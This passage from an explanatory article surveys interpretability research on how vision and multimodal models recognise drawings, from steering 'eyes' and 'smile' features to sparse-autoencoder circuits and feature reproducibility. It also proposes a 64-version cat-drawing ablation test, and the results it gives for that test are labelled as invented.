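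One feature activated on the eyes in both formats and on prose about eyes in several languages. Models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 had similar features for other parts, such as mouths and ears, and for whole dogs and cats.

The "eyes" feature depends on context. An @ on its own doesn't activate it, but a single underscore, a forehead made of slashes and two @ signs are enough, even without the rest of the face. In SVG, one circle for the face is enough context for the circles that follow it to activate the feature. When the researchers kept the whole face but moved the eyes to the start of the text, the activation disappeared.

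They ran similar tests on drawings of dogs, using a base version of Sonnet 4.5:

| Change to the SVG code | Effect on the features |
|---|---|
| One eye moved to the top, before the torso | The "eyes" feature no longer responds to that eye, but still responds to the other one |
| The curves for the mouth and tail moved away from the eyes | The "mouth" feature responds most to the dog's red collar, and also to the bell on it |
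| The nose of a dog drawn by a person moved from before the eyes to after them | A "nose" feature becomes active |

Reordering the code leaves every shape in the same place on the page, although it can change which shape covers which, so these results are mostly about reading order. The collar might activate the "mouth" feature because a rounded red rectangle looks like a mouth, or because it now comes close to the eyes in the code. The researchers don't say which. Either way, an active "mouth" feature doesn't prove that the drawing has a mouth there.

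The evidence on colour is unclear. Anthropic lists the colour of the circles among the clues that affect the "eyes" feature in Haiku 3.5, but later describes the features of both models as quite resilient to changes in colour and radius. Both could be true if colour has a small effect, but the study gives no numbers.

### From a smile to a frown

The researchers then tested whether the features could change what the model draws. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model drew nearly the same face with the smile a little lower. When they steered against a "say smile" feature, it drew a frown. With about half as much steering, the mouth was a straight line. Steering against the same feature also turned the smile in the ASCII face into a frown.

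Steering towards "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and steering towards "say wrinkles" added wrinkles. The drawings kept the bold colours and round shapes of the original.

"Say" in these names marks what Anthropic calls motor features, which make the model more likely to write a particular word next. Perceptual features become active when the input contains the thing they represent. Motor features worked better for steering, so the feature that best detects a smile may not be the one that best produces it.

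The model adds ears, whiskers and a muzzle when a researcher steers it towards cats. The steering test didn't involve naming drawings, so it can't show which of these three parts the model would need to recognise a drawing as a cat. Steering against the smile feature produced a frown, but this doesn't show what happens when the feature is absent, because steering against a feature can push the activations well past that point.

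Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The study shows selected examples and doesn't report how often the effects occur. The models also read these drawings as text, not pixels. Freitas and colleagues found that a model can name some drawings from their coordinates alone. But text lists the parts in a fixed order, with the eyes before or after the face, and a pixel image has no such order.

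### One neuron for Spider-Man

Researchers had already found internal features that respond to drawings, in a model that does take pixels as input. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied single units, or neurons, in a version of CLIP based on a ResNet. One neuron near the output responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to a picture of the word "spider". A 2005 study of the human brain inspired the work by finding a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

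For comparison, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a neuron from Inception v1, an older photograph classifier, that responds to photographs of people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces. This fits Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that much of CLIP's skill with drawings comes from the many drawings in its training data.

The Spider-Man neuron represents a subject rather than one of its parts. It responds to the written word "spider", which has no mask, web pattern or red and blue suit, so no single visual attribute can explain all its responses. If the neuron is active on a drawing, the model has detected something related to spiders or Spider-Man, but the activation doesn't show whether the mask or the colours caused it.

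OpenAI, which developed CLIP, also reports neurons that respond to art styles, so at least this version of CLIP has internal features for a picture's style as well as its subject. Anthropic leaves open whether its text-reading models have features for style.

A model can hold information about something without having a single neuron for it. CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron. They suspect that a direction across many neurons, or some more complicated pattern, holds the information. A model with no "whiskers" neuron could likewise still use whiskers to recognise a drawing.

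A CLIP neuron related to finance responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Adding those characters to a picture of a dog made CLIP label the picture "piggy bank". This suggests that the neuron affects the model's answer, although the characters change other activations too. In any test of drawings, a caption or signature could likewise affect the label more than the lines do.

### From green to Granny Smith

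Sparse autoencoders can find properties that a model spreads across many neurons, which are missed when neurons are studied one at a time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of three vision transformers, CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary classifier that they call ViT. People then examined 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total, by looking at the pictures and patches that activated each one most. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than single neurons at every layer.

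The early layers mostly had features for colours, lines and other simple patterns, and the later layers had more features for parts and whole objects. One feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many different animals. A feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner fell inside one patch of the model's fixed grid. Shifting a drawing by a few pixels could therefore change which early features are active. Features in the middle layers were harder to name, and some seemed to represent things like the narrow space between two objects.

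Kim and colleagues then looked for circuits, which here are groups of features in successive layers that together produce an answer:

1. In the last layer, the program picks the k features that contribute most to the score for the correct label.
2. In the layer before, it picks the k features that contribute most to the ones already chosen.
3. It repeats this back to the first layer.

The program estimates a feature's contribution by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the feature's activation and its median activation over the dataset. This takes a few seconds per picture.

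The circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, with three features per layer, began with features for green in layers 0 to 5. A feature for round shapes appeared in layer 6, and one for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responded only to Granny Smith apples seemed to combine the colour and the shape, and it dominated the answer from then on.

This comes close to an explanation in terms of attributes, and the researchers tested circuits like it on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. They measured how much of the label's score survived when they kept only the circuit, and how much disappeared when they replaced the circuit's features with their median values. The figures summarise results for circuits of many sizes:

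| | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score kept with only the circuit | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Score kept with only random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Score lost without the circuit | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Score lost without random features | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the circuits are nearly sufficient. The last two are weaker evidence that they are necessary, because removing random features did almost as much damage. The last two rows also show nothing about individual features, since the program removed the whole circuit at once. The model may need the green features to recognise a Granny Smith, but testing this would require removing only those features or recolouring the apple.

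Kim and colleagues did remove single features in another experiment. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph contained a graffiti feature alongside features for containers and wheels. They found misleading features like this for seven classes, and removing them made the model better at distinguishing pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the misleading attribute. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

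The graffiti feature therefore seems to affect the score for "freight car" without being necessary for recognising one. The accuracy figure is weak evidence that the feature is unnecessary, though. Seven classes are only 0.7% of ImageNet's 1,000, so the model could have become noticeably worse at recognising them without much change in its overall accuracy.

### Inside a model that answers in words

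A chatbot that accepts pictures has a language model after its visual encoder, which can be studied in a similar way. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate one of the model's processing steps instead of reproducing its activations. Replacing these steps with transcoders turns much of the computation into links between features. A program estimates the strength of each link, and people name the features and group those with similar functions.

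Features that combined how a thing looks with what it means appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. In the circuit for a photograph of Mars, general features for planets led to more specific ones, and finally to a feature for both the look of Mars and the word "Mars". When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the later features and the answer changed to Earth, which shows that the features have an effect as a group. The test used the version of the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original.

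The researchers' most useful example for drawings is a picture of a hand with six fingers, which the model said had five. In the model's circuit, they found no feature for the number six or for six objects, although the model has features for groups of three. Instead, a visual feature for a hand together with the number five led to the answer "5". An attribute can therefore be plainly visible in a picture without influencing the model's answer.

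The study covers one model, and its authors inspected the effects of interventions but didn't measure them over a large set of pictures. They also couldn't reliably extract features for colours and patterns from the early layers, although they believe the model represents them there. The missing colour features are therefore not evidence that the model ignores colour.

It is also an open question whether the features that respond to the word "eyes" in such a model respond to eyes in a picture too. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP to a language model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained only the connection, so they could use sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on text. The text features began to match the contents of pictures only around layer 18 of 26.

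Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, disagree that the match appears so late. They took the activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then had a program adjust the pixels of a grey picture until its activations pointed in a similar direction. Even at layer 1, GPT-5 could recognise the intended animal in more than half of the pictures for animal words. However, GPT-5 was told that the picture showed an animal, and the test covered only ten animals.

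The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and measures differ. A picture's activations can point roughly towards a word's activations before a text autoencoder can describe them well. Wybitul and colleagues also found that some of their pictures contained writing about the concept instead of showing it. Neither study tested parts such as eyes or whiskers, so we don't yet know whether a text feature for a part would work on a drawing made of pixels.

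### Is an active feature a needed feature?

These studies variously report that a feature is active on a drawing, that steering it changes the model's output, or that the model needs it for its answer. A feature can be active without changing the output when steered, and it can change the output without being needed for the answer.

The imaginary model from the previous section shows the difference. It answers "cat" when its margin is above zero, and ears add 3 to the margin while orange adds only 0.5. Suppose each attribute now has its own internal feature with a normal coefficient of 1, and the model also has a feature for black outlines that doesn't affect the margin. For a drawing with all of these attributes, the results are:

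| Feature | Active on the drawing | Doubling it raises the margin | Removing it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black outlines | Yes | No | No |
| Orange | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ears | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Steering can make the orange feature look more important than it is. A drawing with only ears and an orange fill has a margin of −0.2, so the model doesn't answer "cat". Doubling the coefficient for orange raises the margin to 0.3 and changes the answer to "cat", even though orange never changes the answer at its normal strength.

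Steering a feature can have an effect even if the feature wasn't active at first. When Anthropic strengthened the "say cat" feature, the smiley face gained whiskers.

Whether the model needs a feature also depends on the rest of the drawing. Without the whiskers feature, the model still labels the complete drawing as a cat, but it no longer does so for a drawing with only ears and whiskers. A removal test on one drawing therefore can't show what the model needs to recognise every cat.

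Removing an internal feature isn't the same as removing a part from the drawing, because the model may infer the missing part from the rest of the drawing, as Canizales and colleagues found.

### Does another training run find the same features?

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers. If the features it finds belong to the model being studied, different starting numbers should lead to the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each feature from one training run with a feature from another. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and one for writing it, and they counted a pair as shared if both directions matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

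Two autoencoder runs on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared only 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with a larger autoencoder of about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, so a feature can be easy to name without being reproducible. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

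Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a less discouraging result. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their test was easier to pass because it compared only the directions for writing, and their autoencoders were smaller. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

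Different runs found different directions for the unstable features, but these directions covered similar regions of the activation space, so the features weren't just noise. The directions may be differently rotated axes for the same region. If so, the region is a property of the model, while the individual features depend partly on the training run.

For vision models, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what the features do. Li removed a feature from an encoder, put it back, and then removed its closest match from another training run. A pair passed if the two removals had nearly the same effect on the encoder's output, meaning that the difference between the effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings, all on photographs, and tested 2,560 pairs per setting:

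| Encoder and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images and texts. When Li shuffled the matches at random, no pairs passed, so even 12% is far from chance. But in most runs, removing a feature from the middle of DINOv2 would give a result specific to that run.

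At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 feature pairs with closely matching directions did not have similar effects. Two features can point the same way but be active on different patches. For example, one might respond to ears in general and the other only to ears against a dark background.

### One part, several features

An autoencoder may also divide one part among several features. Paulo and Belrose describe how a general feature in a small autoencoder can become several specific ones in a larger autoencoder. Sometimes the general feature remains but is inactive where a specific one is active instead. In a language model, a feature for words that start with L might be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Similarly, a general "ears" feature could be inactive on a cat's ears, even though the model had detected them, because the autoencoder has a separate feature for cat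 ears.

There is some evidence of such splitting in vision models too. Li cites work by Mencattini and colleagues showing that sparse autoencoders can split one visual concept across several features, because they are designed on the assumption that features are independent. Yang and colleagues often saw many nearly identical visual features active at once in Gemma 3. Removing just one of these features may change nothing, as with the duplicate ear units in the previous section.

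Splitting might also explain why so many of Li's pairs failed, since one feature in the first run could correspond to several in the second. To test this, Li built replacements from several features, using either a sum of at most eight or a weighted sum of all of them. Even the better method raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 at layer 6 of DINOv2, and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11. This suggests that few of the pairs failed because a feature had split into several that a simple sum could recombine.

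Li also wanted to know whether a feature that passes has the same name in both runs, but the labels available for the photographs named too few of the features to answer this. So even if removing a feature has the same effect in both runs, a person might call it "ears" in one and something else in the other.

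## How could one test a single drawing from start to finish?

A tester can put each attribute in its own layer of the drawing, switch the layers on and off, and show the model every combination. Because the tester changes the drawing itself, the test doesn't depend on whether another training run would find the same internal features. The following experiment is a proposal that combines published methods, and the results in the tables for the cat are invented.

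### Sixty-four cats

The cat is a vector drawing, which stores shapes instead of pixels, so a program can hide one shape without touching the others. The program can switch six attributes:

- the ears
- the whiskers
- the stripes
- the tail
- the fill, which is orange when on and white when off
- the shading, which leaves plain lines when off

Six attributes, each on or off, give 2⁶ = 64 versions of the drawing. All of them share the same outline of the head and body, legs, eyes and mouth. If the model answers "cat" even when all six attributes are off, these shared parts are enough for it to recognise the cat, and the test has to start again with a plainer drawing.

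Removing an attribute must not leave traces. If the ears are removed, for example, the outline of the head has to be closed, or the model will get a head with two gaps. The stripes should be black and the shading grey, so that neither changes when the fill does. The model receives each version as a picture with a neutral file name in a new conversation, because earlier answers could influence later ones.

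The tester asks an open-ended question, such as "What does this drawing show? Answer in one or two words," and decides in advance that "kitten" and "tabby" count as correct and that "tiger" and "animal" don't. Asking 20 times about each version takes 64 × 20 = 1,280 queries. The same test with 12 attributes would take 81,920 queries.

### What 20 correct answers are worth

If the model answers correctly with probability p, it gets 20 out of 20 with probability p²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the lower bound:

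p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

So if all 20 answers are correct, the tester can be 95% confident that the model recognises this version at least 86% of the time. This is a one-sided bound, since only the lower limit matters. If 19 of the 20 are correct, the bound falls to about 78%.

A version of the drawing could count as recognised if the model answers all 20 queries correctly, and as not recognised if it answers ten or fewer correctly, since that result puts its true rate below about 70%. Scores from 11 to 19 would need more queries. Without them, the rule would be too strict, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets all 20 correct in only 54% of such tests.

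The 95% confidence level applies to each version separately. To be 95% confident in all 64 bounds at once, the tester has to replace 0.05 with 0.05/64, which lowers the bound for a perfect score to about 70%.

The bound also covers only one picture and one wording of the question. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked two models the same questions about pictures five times. On average, the most common answer to a question made up about 93% of the answers. Repetition shows how stable an answer is, but the tester would probably learn more from another drawing of a cat than from a 21st answer about the first.

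### Reading the results

Suppose the model recognises every version with both ears and whiskers. It also recognises two versions without whiskers, which have ears, stripes, a tail and a white fill, with or without shading. That makes 18 recognised versions out of 64. Some of the rows are:

| Attributes switched on | "Cat" in 20 answers | Most common other answer |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 20 | |
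| All except the ears | 3 | Otter |
| All except the whiskers | 1 | Tiger |
| Ears, whiskers | 20 | |
| Ears | 4 | Bear |
| Whiskers | 1 | Seal |
| None | 0 | Bear |
| Ears, tail | 5 | Bear |
| Ears, tail, orange | 5 | Fox |
| Ears, tail, stripes | 20 | |
| Ears, tail, stripes, orange | 1 | Tiger |

To check whether a set of attributes is sufficient, the tester checks that the model recognises every version that contains it. Sixteen versions have both ears and whiskers, and the model recognises all of them. Neither attribute is enough alone, so {ears, whiskers} is a minimal sufficient set. Ears, tail and stripes are enough when everything else is off, but they aren't a sufficient set because adding an orange fill changes the model's answer to "tiger".

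To find the contrastive sets, the tester starts from the complete drawing and removes attributes. Removing only the ears changes the answer, and so does removing only the whiskers, so each is a contrastive set on its own. But if the orange fill has already been removed, removing the whiskers doesn't change the answer, because the model recognises a white cat with ears, stripes and a tail. A tester who started from a white cat would therefore conclude that the whiskers were unnecessary.

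The table also shows whether adding an attribute ever destroys recognition. Each attribute has 32 pairs of versions that differ only in that attribute, for a total of 192 pairs. In two of these pairs, the model recognises the version without the orange fill but not the version with it. Canizales and colleagues had to assume that such cases don't occur, because they had too many concepts to try every combination.

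An interaction means that the effect of one attribute depends on another. With all other attributes fixed, the tester can calculate it from the share of correct answers:

interaction = share with both − share with only the first − share with only the second + share with neither

For ears and whiskers, with everything else off, this is 1.00 − 0.20 − 0.05 + 0 = 0.75. Together, the two have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For stripes and orange, on a cat with ears and a tail, it is 0.05 − 1.00 − 0.25 + 0.25 = −0.95, because the orange fill cancels the benefit of the stripes.

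The tester can use all 1,280 answers by averaging an effect over all settings of the other attributes, but the average can hide the most interesting cases. For example, if the orange fill makes no difference outside the two "tiger" pairs, its average effect is a loss of only about six percentage points.

### Editing one attribute of a photograph

Photographs don't come in layers, so researchers need an image generator to change one attribute, and the generator may change other things too.

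*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, an early method that trains a generator together with the classifier under study, so that the generator's settings control attributes that affect the classifier's answer. A program then changes one setting at a time and measures the effect on the classifier's score. For a classifier that separated cats from dogs, the most influential attributes included pointed or drooping ears, the shape of the eyes, and an open or closed mouth.

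Up to ten of these changes flipped the label for only 25.0% of the cat and dog photographs, and it took 40 changes to flip 94%. For species of wild cat, which look more alike, ten changes flipped 66.7%. This measures how many changes are enough to turn one label into another, not which attributes are enough to keep the original label.

The researchers showed people animations of the changes to check that each setting controlled a single attribute. For cats and dogs, people who saw two examples of a change picked out another animation of the same change 93.3% of the time. People could therefore tell the changes apart, but a setting could still have altered details that nobody noticed.

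*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edited photographs in ways meant to leave the correct label unchanged. One program wrote a caption for a photograph, a language model changed one thing in the caption, and an image generator edited the photograph to match. The change could affect the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style. For example, replacing the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers stopped a ResNet-50 from recognising the sled.

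Across 781 edited pictures from 15 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell by between 4.2 points (ConvNeXt) and 8.0 points (CLIP). The share of labels that changed may have been higher, since some answers could have changed from wrong to right. Background changes affected the models' confidence most, followed by style changes.

Prabhu and colleagues also had the generator reproduce the photographs without any edit. Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, so generating a picture did little harm by itself. Fifteen people then judged a sample of the edits and found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. Such checks are necessary because some edits fail. One turned a typewriter into a stapler although the correct label was "space bar", and another turned a woman into a lifeguard but also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles.

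Unusual combinations are still difficult for newer diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) asked one for a blue jay with a yellow crown, and it drew an ordinary blue jay. They solved this by also generating a bird that naturally has the desired attribute, and making the two pictures share much of the early noise removal.

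Bader and colleagues' collection has 38,400 pictures of birds, each with one substituted colour, shape or pattern. For each combination of bird and attribute, they generated 500 pictures, and a question-answering model selected the 50 it was most confident had the right attribute. People then checked a sample for every attribute and looked for other changes to the bird. The study tested whether models could detect the new attribute, not whether they would name the bird differently. The models often failed, apparently because they inferred the attributes from the species. For example, one reported a blue crown on a blue jay whose crown was yellow.

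*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that SUB doesn't show the same bird before and after the change. That study therefore made pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute. The layers of the cat drawing provide such pairs automatically.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which builds a classifier into an image generator so that a user can switch named concepts on or off. A mask calculated as the picture forms confines the changes to the most relevant regions. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the method flipped labels at least as often as earlier methods and distorted the pictures less. Restricting the edits to six fixed switches rules out noise that people can't see, which an unrestricted search for the smallest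 change that flips a label can produce.

In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) asked a model a question about a picture and had it explain its answer. They then had an image editor change something the explanation mentioned. A program outlined the relevant object and compared the pictures before and after. It accepted an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. The 30% limit is generous, since an accepted edit could alter more than a quarter of the surroundings.

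With the cat drawing, the tester can require that no pixel outside the switched layer changes. But an edit that meets this requirement can still affect more than one attribute. For example, removing the ears also changes the outline of the head and the number of lines.

### An extra leg that models don't count

Even after a perfect edit, an unchanged answer is ambiguous. The model may not need the attribute, or it may not have detected that the attribute was gone.

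Vo and colleagues showed how often models overlook a visible change. They gave 91 animals an extra leg, which produced three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and changed single cells in grids with a regular pattern. The altered Adidas logo, for example, had four stripes instead of three. People checked all the generated pictures and rejected poor or debatable ones.

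Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no mistakes when they identified the unaltered subjects and counted their parts. On the altered pictures, they usually gave the answer that would have been right for the original:

| | Correct answers | Familiar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
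| Average of all seven kinds | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The newer GPT-5 averaged 30.72%. People who saw the altered animals for two seconds counted the legs correctly 93.75% of the time, so the extra leg was easy to see.

*CounterCount* (2026) objects that the altered pictures make it hard to separate the influence of prior knowledge from the limits of perception. Counting stripes in a flag is hard even for a model with no expectations about flags. For animals, Vo and colleagues have some evidence against this objection from a small model called LLaVA-OneVision. A simple classifier trained on the activations of the model's visual encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model was right only 49.71% of the time, because it answered "four" for nearly all of them. At least in this model, information about the extra leg was available but didn't affect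 the answer.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the answers before and after each edit in 197 of these pairs. A model it calls Qwen-3B counted correctly in 138 of the original pictures and gave the same number after the edit in 131 of those cases.

All of these results are about counting, not naming. A five-legged puma should still be called a puma. But if a model can report four legs when there are five, it may also treat a cat without whiskers as if it had them.

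### Asking about the whiskers

The tester therefore needs a second question about the attribute itself, in a separate conversation. For the versions without whiskers, the two answers can combine in four ways:

| Name | Does the model report whiskers? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | No | The model registered the change and didn't need the whiskers in this version |
| Cat | Yes | The model may not have registered the change, or may have inferred the whiskers from the rest |
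| Something else | No | The whiskers made the difference, if the complete version was a cat |
| Something else | Yes | The edit affected the name, but the second answer is unreliable |

In the second row, the model doesn't need the drawn whiskers to answer "cat" in this version, but it may still represent them internally, as Canizales and colleagues found for objects removed from photographs.

A model that always answers "yes" would look perfect on drawings with whiskers, so the tester has to ask about both kinds and compare:

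detection = share of "yes" when the attribute is present − share of "yes" when it is absent

Detection is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that ignores the picture. Vo and colleagues asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and got the correct "yes" for all the originals. For the altered pictures, only 25.11% of the answers were a correct "no". If the rest were all "yes", detection was 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25.

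The wording of the second question matters too. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above the picture, counting accuracy fell by 4.49 points, so it is safer to ask "Are there thin lines on either side of the nose?" than "Does this cat have whiskers?" Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by just 1.87 points, so that instruction won't solve the problem. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), making both the picture and the prompt less familiar helped all 14 models on four of the counting tasks. The tester could try something similar by repeating the question with the drawing upside down.

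*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) scores answers about altered pictures as correct, biased towards the familiar answer, or other. The same categories would separate answers that include whiskers by default from confused ones.

Another option is to ask the model to explain its answer, as Ding and colleagues did. After an edit, they accept the same answer if the remaining evidence supports it, but the new explanation must not mention anything the edit removed. In one example, a model kept referring to a racket's strings after the editor had replaced them with a solid surface. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a consistent answer and explanation in 60% of the tests, as judged by another language model. The figure was 54% in a check where a different judge also chose what to edit. A yes-or-no question is easier to score and doesn't depend on what the model includes in an explanation.

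Asking about all six attributes five times for each version adds 6 × 64 × 5 = 1,920 queries.

### Controls

The result for one cat may depend on how somebody drew it. The tester could use five cats drawn by different people, ask four questions about each version of each cat, and still need only 1,280 queries. The 86% bound would no longer hold for any single drawing, but a set that worked for all five cats would be stronger evidence about cats in general. If the sets differ between drawings, the tester should report them separately instead of averaging them.

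Drawings of other animals that can have ears and whiskers, such as a rabbit, a fox and a tiger, can test whether those parts identify a cat. If the model also labels a rabbit with these parts "cat", then {ears, whiskers} is sufficient partly because the model tends to answer "cat". A blank page tests this tendency more directly, since any answer of "cat" is a guess.

Scrambled drawings keep the same shapes but move them to random places. If a scrambled cat still gets the label "cat", the model needs the parts but not their arrangement. The tester should also take the complete cat and delete a few other short lines with the same total length as the whiskers. If that harms recognition just as much, the whiskers may have mattered only as extra detail.

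The open question should come first, because a list of possible answers gives the model information. A second round can offer four choices, once with easy alternatives such as "teapot" and once with the harder "fox", "lynx" and "tiger". Kisel and colleagues found that results for photographs differed greatly between such lists.

Testing people on the same drawings shows whether a model's failure is surprising, since perhaps nobody can recognise the version with only a tail. Each participant should see only one version of the cat, as in Ullman and colleagues' study of cropped pictures. Collecting twenty answers per version then requires 1,280 people, although each of them could also name one version of the fox and one of the rabbit. All participants need the same viewing time, because people who saw Vo and colleagues' altered animals for only 0.2 seconds counted the legs correctly 50% of the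 time.
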